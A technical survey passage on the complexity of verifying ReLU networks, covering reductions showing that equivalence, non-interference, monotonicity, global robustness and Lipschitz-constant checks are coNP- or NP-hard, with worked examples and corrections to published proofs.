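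For example, suppose we ask whether the network N from the first section, which computes the larger of two inputs, reaches 9 when both inputs lie between 0 and 10, and let ε = 1. At (9.5, 3) all the conditions hold. The largest value is d_max = 0.5, so d* = 1.5 and the two networks output 9.5 and 11. At (8.5, 3) the output of N is too low. The condition N ≥ 9 gives 9 − 8.5 + 1 = 1.5, so d* = 0.5 and the networks output 8.5 and 9, a difference within the tolerance. At (5, 3) d* = 0 and the networks agree exactly.

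This reduction works for every ReLU network N, including trained ones, so a complete ε-equivalence checker could be used to decide any reachability question. Since the conditions on the input are part of the second network, checking ε-equivalence is hard even when the region R is the whole input space. Conversely, the product network from the previous section reduces ε-equivalence to reachability, so the two problems differ in difficulty by at most a polynomial factor.

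The 2021 proof relied on the claim by Katz and colleagues that reachability is NP-complete. Their proof of that claim had a gap in the membership argument and a flaw in the part of the hardness argument that forces the inputs to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange repaired both. The membership argument for ε-equivalence had the same gap, and Teuber and colleagues point out in their later paper that the same repair closes it.

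The 2021 theorem covers every p-norm, but its written proof treats only the ℓ∞ norm. The hardness half extends to the other norms if the construction adds d* to only one output, because all p-norms agree on a vector with a single non-zero entry. The previous section's limits on the choice of distance also apply to the membership half.

### Top-1 equivalence

For classifiers, the complexity of top-1 equivalence remained open until 2024, when Teuber and colleagues proved that it is also coNP-complete. The 2021 construction does not carry over because a counterexample to top-1 equivalence requires the second network to give some class a strictly higher output than the class chosen by the first. A counterexample to ε-equivalence only requires a gap of at least ε, which is a non-strict condition like those in the reachability problem.

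Suppose that the first network always chooses class 1 by a clear margin. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so if the second network scores class 2 strictly higher than class 1 at one input, it also does so at all sufficiently close inputs. The set of counterexamples can therefore never be a single point. But non-strict conditions such as x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1 can hold together at a single point, so no second network has its counterexamples exactly where both of these conditions hold. A first network whose outputs tie at such points could avoid this problem, but the hardness would then depend on inputs to which the first network assigns no clear class.

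Teuber and colleagues solve this by starting from a version of reachability in which all conditions are strict. They first have to show that this version is NP-complete. Strict conditions cannot force an input to be exactly 0 or 1, so the proof allows values that are nearly 0 or nearly 1. It chooses a small tolerance t, restricts each input to the range from −t to 1 + t, clamps it to a value x between 0 and 1, and computes

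B(x) = t − x + ReLU(2x − 1).

Then 0 < B(x) < t holds only if x lies strictly between 0 and t or strictly between 1 − t and 1. For example, B(0.5) = t − 0.5, which is negative.

The network then counts clauses as in the simple translation. With nearly true and nearly false inputs, a true clause has a value above 1 − t and a false clause a value below 3t. The count is therefore above m(1 − t) if all m clauses are true, and below m − 1 + 3t if at least one is false. The proof uses t smaller than 1/(m + 3) so that these ranges don't overlap. For three clauses and t = 0.1, the count is above 2.7 if all the clauses are true and below 2.3 otherwise.

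The published conditions also require the count to be strictly less than m, which is impossible for some satisfiable formulas. For example, (a ∨ a ∨ a) is satisfiable, but its only clause has the value exactly 1 whenever a is nearly true, so the count is never below m = 1. Raising the limit from m to m + 1 fixes this and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

The second half of the proof reduces strict reachability for a network f to top-1 equivalence of two two-class classifiers. If y is the first output of f, the first classifier outputs y + 1 and y − 1, so it always chooses class 1. For the second classifier, the proof rewrites each strict condition as a quantity that must be negative. The classifier uses ReLU units to compute the largest of these quantities, d, and outputs d and −d. If all the conditions hold, d is negative and class 2 has the larger output. If any condition fails,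 d is at least 0 and class 1 has the larger output or ties with class 2. The two classifiers therefore disagree exactly at the solutions to the reachability problem.

The violation gadget gives a shorter proof of hardness. Let one classifier always output ½ for class 1 and 0 for class 2, and let the other output ½ for class 1 and g for class 2. The second classifier chooses class 2 only where g exceeds ½. Since g is either 0 everywhere or reaches 1 somewhere, strict and non-strict inequalities give the same answer. The longer proof, however, applies to any network f and any strict conditions, including those that leave no such gap between the two cases.

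Exact, ε- and top-1 equivalence are thus all coNP-complete, but one may be harder than another for a given tool to check. A later section describes a technique that speeds up checks of ε-equivalence but not of top-1 equivalence.

### Non-interference

In computer security, a program satisfies non-interference if its public output does not depend on its secret input. For a neural network N with public input features p and secret input features s, this means that N(p, s) = N(p, s′) for all values of p, s and s′. The property compares two runs of one network, but Wurm shows that it can be restated as equivalence.

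His reduction creates two networks that both take the triple (p, s, s′) as input. One computes N(p, s) and the other computes N(p, s′), so they are equivalent exactly when N satisfies non-interference. For example, suppose N is the network that computes the larger of x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is secret. On the triple (4, 1, 9), the two networks output 4 and 9, so N violates non-interference. The reduction takes linear time and works for every activation function, so an equivalence checker needs only a new front end to check non-interference.

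Wurm proves hardness by making every input secret, so that non-interference means that the network is constant. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the violation gadget is constantly 0. If the formula is satisfiable, the gadget takes the value 1 at a satisfying assignment and the value 0 where every input is ½. The proof needs both values to show that the gadget is not constant, whereas comparing g with the zero network required only the value 1. Non-interference is therefore coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

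Wurm considers exact non-interference the wrong requirement for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will usually depend on it a little and fail the test, often by a margin too small to matter. He writes that the tolerant requirement people want lies one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. This is true of his formulation, which alternates quantifiers, but a simpler one that only requires the two networks from the reduction to be ε-equivalent stays in coNP. Requiring top-1 equivalence instead gives the bank's condition from the first section, that changing only the sensitive features must not change the decision.

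### What real inputs add

Moving from circuits to networks makes the hardness proof longer, because the network has to neutralise every input that is not 0 or 1, but it does not always make the problem harder. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that, for networks whose inputs can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether the output is always 0 is NP-hard even with three hidden units. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

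Three units are enough to test whether a given split is equal. Each 0/1 input assigns one number to one of two groups. The first unit computes how far the first group's sum is above half the total, and the second computes how far it is below. The third unit provides a small positive constant, and the output subtracts the other two values from it. The output is positive only if the two sums are equal, so the network is 0 on all 0/1 inputs exactly when no equal split exists.

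With real inputs, the same network no longer encodes the partition problem, because setting every input to ½ always gives half the total, whether or not the numbers can be split equally. More generally, for any fixed number of units, the algorithm from the previous section that tries every activation pattern decides the question in polynomial time. It relies on linear programming, which is fast because it allows fractional values, and restricting inputs to 0 and 1 rules these out. The polynomial bound does not apply to the violation gadget, because its number of units grows with the formula.

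However, a proof for real inputs can encode all the variables in a single input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) represents a whole assignment as one real number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and the digit 3 for false. For two variables, the assignment (true, true) becomes 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.3125, and (false, true) becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2 and a ReLU network computes a continuous function. The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between the numbers that start with 1 and those that start with 3, and a continuous function can change value within that gap.

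Most real numbers do not encode an assignment, and rounding each coordinate does not fix this when there is only one coordinate. Bournez and colleagues therefore build a small network with two units per layer and apply it n times in a row. Its output is 0 only on tiny intervals around the 2ⁿ valid codes, which form a fractal pattern, and positive elsewhere. This output serves as a penalty on invalid inputs at the end of the computation. The layers that evaluate the clauses can magnify a small deviation by a factor exponential in mn, so the penalty must be large enough to outweigh the magnified deviation, while the weights must stay short enough to write down in polynomial time.

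An October 2026 preprint concludes that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a network with one input from [0, 1] and four units per layer is 0 everywhere. This is again equivalence with the zero network, but here the function can be plotted as a single curve. The curve is hard to check because it can have exponentially many pieces. Each layer can fold the input interval again, so polynomially many layers are enough to give each of the 2ⁿ assignments its own place on the curve. Wurm co-wrote the preprint, so it is not independent confirmation of his earlier results.

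## Hardness of checking monotonicity

The constructions of the previous section turn an unsatisfiable formula into a network that outputs 0 everywhere. Such a network is monotone, which gives half of a hardness proof for monotonicity. For the other half, a satisfiable formula must give a network whose output falls somewhere as an input rises. The violation gadget alone does not ensure this. If the only clause is a ∨ b, for example, the gadget's output rises with a and b and never falls.

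### Formulas

A Boolean formula is monotone if switching a variable from false to true never switches the formula from true to false. A formula that is false when all its variables are true is monotone exactly when it is unsatisfiable. If it has a satisfying assignment, switching the remaining variables to true one at a time must at some point make the formula false, so it is not monotone. For example, (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) is true when a is true and b is false, but becomes false when b is switched to true. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, it is false everywhere and therefore monotone.

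Wurm used this argument in 2025 to prove that checking monotonicity is coNP-complete for Boolean networks, whose units output 0 or 1 and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1. The reduction first tests whether the all-true input satisfies the formula, which would already settle the satisfiability question.

One can also avoid the test by adding a new variable t to a formula F and asking whether "F and not t" is monotone. This formula is false on the all-true input. If F is satisfiable, then under any assignment that satisfies F, changing t from false to true makes "F and not t" change from true to false. The harder proofs below, for Bayesian networks and ReLU networks, use the same technique.

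### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents random variables as a graph of arrows, with a table for each variable giving its probabilities conditional on the variables that point to it. Doctors can use such a network to estimate the stage of a cancer from test results, and they expect worse results never to lead to a less advanced estimated stage. Van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders proved in *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2012, first published in 2004) that checking whether a network has this property, called monotonicity, is coNPᴾᴾ-complete.

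The class is higher than coNP because a counterexample is harder to check. A counterexample is still two sets of test results, but a single forward pass no longer gives the output. The probability of a stage is a sum over all combinations of values of the unobserved variables, and 30 unobserved yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations. PP is the class for this kind of question, and a typical problem in it asks whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. A problem is in coNPᴾᴾ if its "no" answers have short counterexamples that can be checked in polynomial time with a subroutine for PP. By Toda's theorem, such a subroutine is enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. In polytrees, where at most one path connects any two variables, the sums are easy to compute, and van der Gaag and colleagues show that the problem is then only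 coNP-complete.

Their reduction starts from the question whether some set of observations makes an event E more likely than a threshold p. It adds three yes-or-no variables:

- A is certain if E occurs, and otherwise has probability (½ − p)/(1 − p).
- B is a new observable variable.
- C, the output, is true if A is true and B is false.

The table for A moves the threshold from p to ½. For p = 0.2, the second probability is 0.375. If the observations give E a probability of 0.3, A has probability 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.375 = 0.5625, and if they give E only 0.1, A has probability 0.4375. While B is false, C is therefore more likely true than false exactly when E is more likely than p. Raising B to true makes C certainly false. The most likely value of C falls somewhere exactly when some observations push E above p. (For p above ½ the formula for A gives a negative number, but letting A have probability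 1/(2p) if E occurs and 0 otherwise has the same effect.)

This proof concerns the most likely value of the output. The paper also defines monotonicity for the whole distribution, which requires that higher observations never make higher output values less likely. A change can meet this requirement and still lower the most likely value. For example, if the probabilities of three stages change from 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4 to 0, 0.55 and 0.45, the distribution shifts upwards, but the most likely stage falls from the third to the second. Van der Gaag and colleagues state that the distribution version has the same complexity, but they give no separate proof. The network above does not provide one, because raising B always lowers the probability of C when p is below ½.

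For practical use, they propose an approximate method that runs in polynomial time. It gives each arrow a plus sign if higher values of one variable make higher values of the next more likely, and a minus sign if they make them less likely. It then multiplies signs along paths and combines parallel paths, using a question mark where the signs conflict. A final plus or minus proves monotonicity, while a question mark is inconclusive. On a network for staging oesophageal cancer, the method proved monotonicity for 19 of the 21 test variables that have a natural order. The other two violated it, and one of these violations explained why the network had staged one group of patients incorrectly.

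### ReLU networks

Monotonicity can be checked in polynomial time for some models, and van der Gaag and colleagues mention classification trees as an example. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of inputs, and the number of leaves is at most the size of the tree's description, so a checker can compare every pair of leaves. A ReLU network can have exponentially many linear pieces, so comparing every pair can take exponential time.

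Wurm's 2025 proof that monotonicity is coNP-complete for ReLU networks concerns the broader rules from the first section, "if Ax ≤ Ay, the output at y is at least the output at x". For hardness, he builds a network, much like the violation gadget, that outputs 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable. The proof does not name a matrix, but A = 0 completes it. Then Ax ≤ Ay and Ay ≤ Ax both hold for every pair of inputs, so the rule requires the network to be constant, just as non-interference does when every input is secret. If the formula is satisfiable, the network outputs both 0 and 1 and breaks the rule.

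The same effect can make a rule much stronger than its author intended. With two features and A = (1 0), the rule becomes "if the first feature is at least as large, the score is at least as high", with no condition on the second feature. If two people have the same first feature, the rule applies in both directions, so their scores must be equal. The score therefore cannot depend on the second feature. To hold a feature xⱼ fixed, A needs two rows, one for xⱼ and one for −xⱼ.

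Nobody would impose the rule with A = 0 on a risk score, so this proof leaves open whether the usual requirement, monotonicity in one coordinate with the others held fixed, is just as hard. Wurm settled this in 2026 with a network that adds one input t, between 0 and 1, to the violation gadget g:

M′(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t)

This is "F and not t" for real numbers. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g(z) = 0 for every z, and the output is ReLU(−t) = 0 for every permitted t. If it is satisfiable, some z gives g(z) = 1, and the output for that z is 1 − t, which falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. The network is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

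The three clauses a ∨ b, a ∨ ¬b and ¬a ∨ b from the previous section illustrate this. At a = b = 1 the gadget's output is 1, so M′ falls from 1 to 0. At a = b = 0.8 the gadget's output is 0.2, and M′ falls from 0.2 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 0.2. At a = b = 0.5 the gadget's output is 0, and M′ does not change.

The bounds on t are needed because the output falls for negative t even where g is 0. Replacing t with ReLU(t) removes this need, so the problem stays hard when the inputs can be any real numbers. It also stays hard if small falls are tolerated, because M′ either never falls or falls by 1 somewhere. The same reasoning applies to ε-equivalence.

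Checking monotonicity in several inputs is not much harder in the worst case than checking it in one. If the region R is a box, x can increase to y one coordinate at a time without leaving R, so n separate checks are enough for n inputs. These results concern networks with several hidden layers. A later section covers shallow networks, where a test of slopes becomes relevant.

Wurm's 2025 paper also covers classifiers, for which a rule can require that an input assigned to class i stay in class i when it rises. He shows that checking a numerical score reduces to checking classes. The reduction adds an input a, which the rule holds fixed. The score becomes the output for class 1 and a becomes the output for class 2, so a acts as a threshold for the score. If the score falls from 0.7 to 0.6, then with a = 0.65 the class changes from 1 to 2. If the score never falls, class 1 never changes to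 class 2.

### One rule against a network, and many rules without one

Monotonicity rules often come from algorithms that extract human-readable rules from a trained network. Before comparing these rules with the network, one might check whether the rules themselves are consistent and exhaustive. Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if at least one network obeys all of them, and exhaustive if they leave at most one possible output for every input. He proves that checking either property is in P for monotonicity rules and ReLU networks, although checking a single rule against a given network is coNP-complete.

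Every constant function obeys every monotonicity rule, so a set of such rules is always consistent. It is never exhaustive, because the constant functions 0 and 1 both obey it. An algorithm can decide consistency and exhaustiveness without reading the rules, so we can't infer from this result how hard it is to check whether a network obeys a monotonicity rule.

This is not true of other kinds of rules. Both questions are coNP-hard for Wurm's propositional rules, which require inputs in certain intervals to produce outputs in certain intervals. To show this for consistency, he combines a rule that the output is 0 everywhere with rules that it equals the truth value of a formula on all 0/1 inputs. A network can obey all of these rules only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Adding monotonicity rules to propositional rules can also make a set of rules inconsistent. For example, a network with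 one input cannot be monotone if other rules require the output 1 at x = 0 and the output 0 at x = 1.

### Networks that are monotone by construction

Because checking monotonicity is hard, the usual approach is to build networks that cannot violate it. Wurm considers this reasonable, because it replaces a coNP-complete check with a condition on the form of the network. The simplest condition is that no weight is negative. Raising an input then never lowers a weighted sum, and ReLU is non-decreasing, so the output cannot fall. Biases can have any sign. If the output needs to be monotone in only some inputs, only the weights on paths from those inputs to the output must be non-negative. Checking the signs takes time proportional to the number of weights.

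This restriction removes much of a ReLU network's expressiveness. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) gives a short proof that such a network can compute only convex functions, because sums with non-negative weights and maxima preserve convexity. A convex score can never become less sensitive to an input as that input grows. In the paper's example, every ReLU network without negative weights, whatever its size, differs from √x by at least ⅛ somewhere on the interval from 0 to 1. A credit score in which the first increase in income counts for more than later ones has the same concave shape.

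ReLU networks without negative weights cannot compute some monotone functions, even convex ones. One example is the maximum of two inputs, which the network N from the first section computes with three units and some negative weights. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck et al., 2025) proves that no ReLU network without negative weights can compute this function, or approximate it on the unit square with an average error below a certain positive constant. Without negative weights, raising the inputs can turn units on but never off, so no slope of the function can decrease. The maximum violates this condition because its slope in x₁ is 1 at (0.5, 0) but falls to 0 when x₂ is raised to 1.

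Forbidding negative weights can also increase the number of layers a network needs. Bakaev and colleagues define m₁ = ReLU(x₁), m₂ = ReLU(x₂ + ReLU(x₁)) and so on, adding each new input to the previous result before applying another ReLU. They prove that a network without negative weights needs n hidden layers to compute mₙ. Brunck and colleagues showed in 2026 that when negative weights are allowed, two hidden layers are enough for every continuous piecewise linear function, including mₙ. However, the two-layer network may need many more units.

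Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, prove lower bounds on the number of units needed to compute certain functions, including maximum weight matching. Its inputs are the weights of a graph's edges, and its output is the largest total weight of a set of edges that share no vertex. This function is convex and monotone, and a classical algorithm computes it in polynomial time, but a network without negative weights needs exponentially many units. Such a network can be turned into a linear program by replacing each unit y = ReLU(z) with the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z and minimising the output. Since no later weight is negative, the minimum is the true output. A small network would thus give a small linear program for matching, and Rothvoß proved in 2017 that none exists. The argument fails with negative weights, because making some y larger than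 its true value could lower the output. Nobody knows whether small unrestricted networks can compute this function, so the result does not establish how many extra units the sign restriction requires.

Mikulincer and Reichman show that four layers of threshold units, which output 1 if their sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, can approximate every continuous monotone function on the unit cube without negative weights. For 10 inputs, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an error of 0.1, their formula gives about 10¹⁶ units. Some of this growth is unavoidable. They construct a monotone function of d inputs that unrestricted threshold networks can approximate with a number of units polynomial in d, while those without negative weights need exponentially many for any error below ½. The proof adapts the result that forbidding "not" gates can make a Boolean circuit for a monotone function exponentially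 larger.

Threshold units are hard to train because their slope is 0 almost everywhere. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that ReLU units can replace them if no weight is positive. An even number of sign reversals cancels out, so a network with four layers of such weights still computes a function that never falls. This constraint makes non-convex functions possible, such as ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − x)), which rises from 0 at x = −0.5 to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays flat. They also prove that four layers are enough to approximate every monotone function, but this theorem does not remove the exponential growth in size that Mikulincer and Reichman found for threshold networks.

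Sign restrictions also complicate training, because standard initialization methods assume weights of both signs. Sartor and colleagues propose leaving the weights free and adapting the activation to their sign, and they report that this compares favourably with earlier monotone architectures. Other researchers leave the network unrestricted and add a penalty during training whenever the output falls at a data point. This takes little computation and keeps the network's full expressiveness, but it does not guarantee monotonicity away from the data, so anyone who needs that guarantee still has to run the coNP-complete check on the finished network.

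## Hardness of checking global robustness

Under the most obvious definition, a classifier is globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class. No useful classifier can meet this definition, although designers can build networks that are guaranteed to be monotone. Studying how hard global robustness is to check therefore requires a definition that a useful classifier can satisfy.

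### Why the obvious definition fails

Suppose a classifier puts x in class 1 and x′ in class 2, and the straight line between them lies in the region R. Any sequence of points along the line from x to x′, spaced at most ε apart, includes two consecutive points in different classes, which violates the condition. This holds for every ε > 0 and every kind of classifier. On a connected region, only a classifier that puts all inputs in one class satisfies the definition. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, raised this objection to an earlier definition, which they said no network could satisfy.

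The definition is useless in practice, but checking whether a classifier meets it is still hard. The section on equivalence used a classifier with the scores ½ and g, where g is the output of the violation gadget. This classifier always puts some inputs in class 1, and it puts some in class 2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether a classifier puts every input in the same class is therefore coNP-complete.

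Wurm describes an artificial exception that depends on ties. His classifier has one input x and two scores that add up to 1. The score for class 1 is 0 up to x = −1, rises to ½ at x = −½, stays at ½ until x = ½, and rises to 1 at x = 1. Class 2 therefore has the higher score left of −½, and class 1 has the higher score right of ½. On the strip between these points the scores tie, and Wurm accepts either class. Two inputs at most 1 apart cannot lie on opposite sides of the strip, so they always share an acceptable class. Wurm says the classifier is robust for ε = 1, but his definition requires one class that is acceptable at every input within ε of a given centre. The classifier satisfies this only up to ε = ½. It fails at ε = 1 because the inputs within 1 of x = 0 include both −1, where only class 2 is acceptable, and 1, where only class 1 is. Wurm adds that ordinary training is unlikely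 to produce such strips.

### Definitions that a network can satisfy

Researchers have repaired the definition in several ways, which the table compares on a small classifier. The classifier has one input x between 0 and 10 and scores class 1 as x and class 2 as 10 − x, so its class changes at x = 5. The table gives the thresholds from which each condition holds for ε = 0.1. The last column is for the same classifier with both scores multiplied by 10, which doesn't change its decisions.

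| Condition for all x, x′ within ε | Original scores | Scores times 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No score changes by more than δ | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 |
| If the class of x leads by at least c, x′ has the same class | c just above 0.2 | c just above 2 |
| If the confidence at x exceeds κ, x′ has the same class | κ ≈ 0.55 | κ ≈ 0.88 |
| If the confidences at x and x′ both exceed κ, they have the same class | κ ≈ 0.52 | κ ≈ 0.73 |

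The condition in the first row is the (ε, δ) version of global robustness from the first section. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that it does not express what people want from a classifier, which is that the predicted class stays the same. It does guarantee this for any input whose class leads by more than 2δ, because the leading score falls by at most δ and any rival score rises by at most δ.

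Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen base their own definition on this lead, which they call class confidence, and ask for the smallest c that guarantees robustness. This c is the largest lead among inputs that a permitted change can push out of their class. Robustness still fails at exactly this value, so it is a limit and not a true minimum. This bound depends on the scale of the scores, as the last column shows, so a network with a smaller bound is not necessarily more robust.

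The definition also covers changes other than small independent changes to each pixel. An image with 28 × 28 pixels has 784 variables, and changing every pixel separately adds another 784, for a total of 1,568. Changing the brightness adds the same number to every pixel, so it needs only one extra variable, for a total of 785. Covering a fixed square with black needs no extra variables, so the total stays at 784. A guarantee for all inputs therefore does not always double the number of dimensions.

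*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) measures the confidence at an input as the highest softmax probability, where softmax turns scores z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities e^(zᵢ)/(e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₖ)). Its definition of robustness, in the third row, allows the class to change near a decision boundary as long as the network has low confidence there. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that this definition is too strict for some networks that seem secure, because it forbids a confident decision from changing to a different one even if the new one has low confidence. The paper proposes the weaker condition in the last row, which suits systems that pass low-confidence cases to a person.

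Athavale and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier repair that adds a class for abstaining. The classifier abstains when its two highest probabilities are too close, and the robustness condition is weaker at those inputs. The abstaining strip then separates the other classes, as the ties do in Wurm's exception. A classifier could meet this condition by always abstaining, just as every classifier meets the confidence conditions for κ = 1, so such a guarantee means little unless we know how many inputs it leaves out.

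Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models*, instead consider only realistic inputs. A generative model turns random noise into images of a given class, such as the digit 8. A classifier is robust in their sense if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it correctly classifies the images generated from all noise vectors within ε of a random one. This definition allows decision boundaries as long as the model rarely produces images near them. Some tolerance is necessary anyway, because 4 of 100 generated digits were unusable or misidentified when five people looked at them. Estimating the probability to within about 0.01 takes about 10,000 local robustness checks, which would run for three and a half days at 30 seconds per check. Because the definition replaces "for all x" with a probability, a single counterexample no longer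 refutes the property, and the certificate argument for coNP does not apply.

The version with leads is in coNP, because a counterexample has to satisfy linear conditions once the certificate names the class i of x and the class j that catches up with it at x′. This version is also coNP-hard, leaving aside the paper's assumption that every class occurs somewhere. In the classifier with the scores ½ and g, class 1 leads by ½ when every input is ½, and changing each input by at most ½ reaches a satisfying assignment, if there is one.

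Softmax makes exact checking harder. With two classes, the confidence exceeds κ when the higher score leads the other by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is irrational for every rational κ except ½. With more classes, the condition is not linear in the scores. Athavale and colleagues therefore replace softmax with a piecewise linear approximation. Their bound on its inaccuracy is 0 for two classes and 0.5 for ten, plus a small error that the user can choose.

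### From global robustness to equivalence

The (ε, δ) version has none of these difficulties. The certificate argument shows that it is in coNP, and Wurm proves the same upper bound by reducing the problem to exact equivalence.

Exact equivalence allows no conditions on the inputs, so the network itself has to ensure that x and x′ are close. Wurm's network N′ takes x and a second list of numbers y, which can have any real values. For each yᵢ it computes the offset

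o(yᵢ) = 2ε · (ReLU(yᵢ) − ReLU(yᵢ − 1) − ½).

The difference of the two ReLU terms is yᵢ clamped to the range from 0 to 1, so the offset takes exactly the values from −ε to ε. N′ then runs N on x and on x + o(y). For each output j, it computes how far the change exceeds δ in either direction:

ReLU(N(x + o(y))ⱼ − N(x)ⱼ − δ) and ReLU(N(x)ⱼ − N(x + o(y))ⱼ − δ).

N is globally robust exactly when every output of N′ is 0 for all x and y, so we can check global robustness by testing whether N′ is equivalent to the zero network. If R is a box, further clamps can keep both inputs inside it.

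The formula in Wurm's 2024 paper has ε where 2ε is needed, so its offsets cover only half the range. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.15, the approximate-maximum network from the first section violates global robustness between (9.9, 0.1) and (10, 0), where its output changes by 0.203. With the corrected formula, y = (1, 0) gives the offsets 0.1 and −0.1, and N′ outputs 0.053. With the printed formula, no offset is larger than 0.05, so the output never changes by more than 0.102. N′ would then be 0 everywhere, and the network would wrongly pass the robustness check. Replacing ε with 2ε repairs the proof without any other change.

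### From 3SAT to global robustness

To prove the lower bound, Wurm reduces 3SAT to deciding whether a network violates global robustness. His network is nearly the same as the violation gadget without its last stage, so it outputs the sum of the m clause values.

As in the gadget, this sum is 0 when every input is ½. If some assignment satisfies all m clauses, the output ranges from 0 to m; otherwise it is at most m − 1. Setting δ = m − ½ separates the two cases, because two outputs can differ by more than δ only if the formula is satisfiable.

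For the clauses a ∨ b, a ∨ ¬b and ¬a ∨ b, the network outputs 3 at (1, 1) and 0 at (½, ½). These outputs differ by more than δ = 2.5, so the network is not globally robust. Adding the clause ¬a ∨ ¬b makes the formula unsatisfiable and raises δ to 3.5. The largest output is still 3, so the network is now globally robust.

Wurm sets ε to infinity, so that every pair of inputs counts as close. However, ε = ½ is enough, since every 0/1 input lies within ½ of the point where all inputs are ½. Multiplying the inputs by 1/(2ε) before they enter the network gives the same result for any other ε > 0, so global robustness is coNP-complete even when ε is small.

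### The Lipschitz constant

If a network's Lipschitz constant is L, the network is globally robust for every ε with δ = L·ε. But a network can be globally robust for a particular ε and δ even if its Lipschitz constant is greater than δ/ε. For example, a function that is flat except for one linear rise of 0.05 over a width of 0.001 has a Lipschitz constant of 50, but its output never changes by more than 0.05.

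The Lipschitz constant is defined over all pairs of inputs, but for a ReLU network with one output on all real inputs, it equals the slope of the steepest linear piece. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) includes a short proof. The line from x to x′ crosses finitely many pieces, and the average slope along the line cannot exceed the steepest slope among them. When the distance between inputs is their largest coordinate difference, the slope of a piece is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The approximate-maximum network is steepest where it equals 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant is 2.0294, compared with 1 for the exact-maximum network.

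The number of pieces again makes the problem difficult. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distances is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks. In such a network, each unit that is on adds a fixed vector to the slope. If the weights allow every activation pattern, finding the steepest piece means choosing the units whose vectors have the longest sum. The squared length of this sum is a quadratic function of the units' on/off bits, and Scaman and Virmaux reduce from the NP-hard problem of optimising such functions over the corners of a cube.

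Froese and colleagues used the multicoloured clique problem from the section on equivalence to extend the result to all p-norms. Their network adds up T = k + k(k − 1)/2 small functions, one for each vertex and edge of the k-vertex clique the problem asks for. All T functions can be positive at the same input only if the graph contains such a clique. An extra input y shifts all the other inputs together, so that each positive function can add 8T to the slope in the direction of y. If the clique exists, the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². Otherwise, on every piece, at least one function is 0, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. For k = 3, T is 6 and the two bounds are 288 and 280.

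A gap of 8 in 288 rules out exact computation but not a good estimate. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that estimation is also hard by relating it to finding the largest set of a graph's vertices with no edges between them. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3SAT, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

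The violation gadget also gives the stronger result that the Lipschitz constant is hard to approximate within any factor, however large. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0; otherwise the Lipschitz constant is positive. An estimate within any factor must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. The gadget's final threshold makes this possible by turning the small gap between m − 1 and m into the difference between zero and non-zero. Froese and colleagues use the same step, adding one ReLU unit in a further layer, to show that two hidden layers are enough for this result.

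Wurm's 2024 paper gives another hardness proof, for deciding whether the ratio of output change to input change stays below a given limit. He uses his 3SAT network with the limit 2m − 1. If the formula is satisfiable, the output rises from 0 to m over a distance of ½, a ratio of 2m. If it is unsatisfiable, he argues briefly that the output rises in a straight line from its minimum to its maximum, so the ratio is at most 2m − 2.

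This step fails because a clause can reach its cap before the inputs reach 0 or 1. The unsatisfiable formula with four clauses is a counterexample. At (0.75, 0.75), the literals a and b are both 0.5, so the clauses have the values 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The output has risen to 2 over a distance of 0.25, and this ratio of 8 exceeds the formula's limit of 7.

The proof works if each clause takes the largest of its literal values instead of their capped sum. The four clauses then have values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the ratio is 6. In general, each clause has slope at most 2. If the formula is unsatisfiable, then on each piece at least one clause is 0 throughout, so the ratio between any two inputs is at most 2(m − 1). The repaired argument covers both the local version, which measures the ratio from one fixed input, and the global version.

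The problem is easier when all weights after the first layer are non-negative, because the network then computes a convex function. Froese and colleagues can find its Lipschitz constant for the ℓ₁ distance by solving two linear programs per input variable. For the ℓ∞ distance, their method needs one program for each combination of signs, or 2ⁿ programs for n input variables.

### Why cheap upper bounds do not contradict the hardness results

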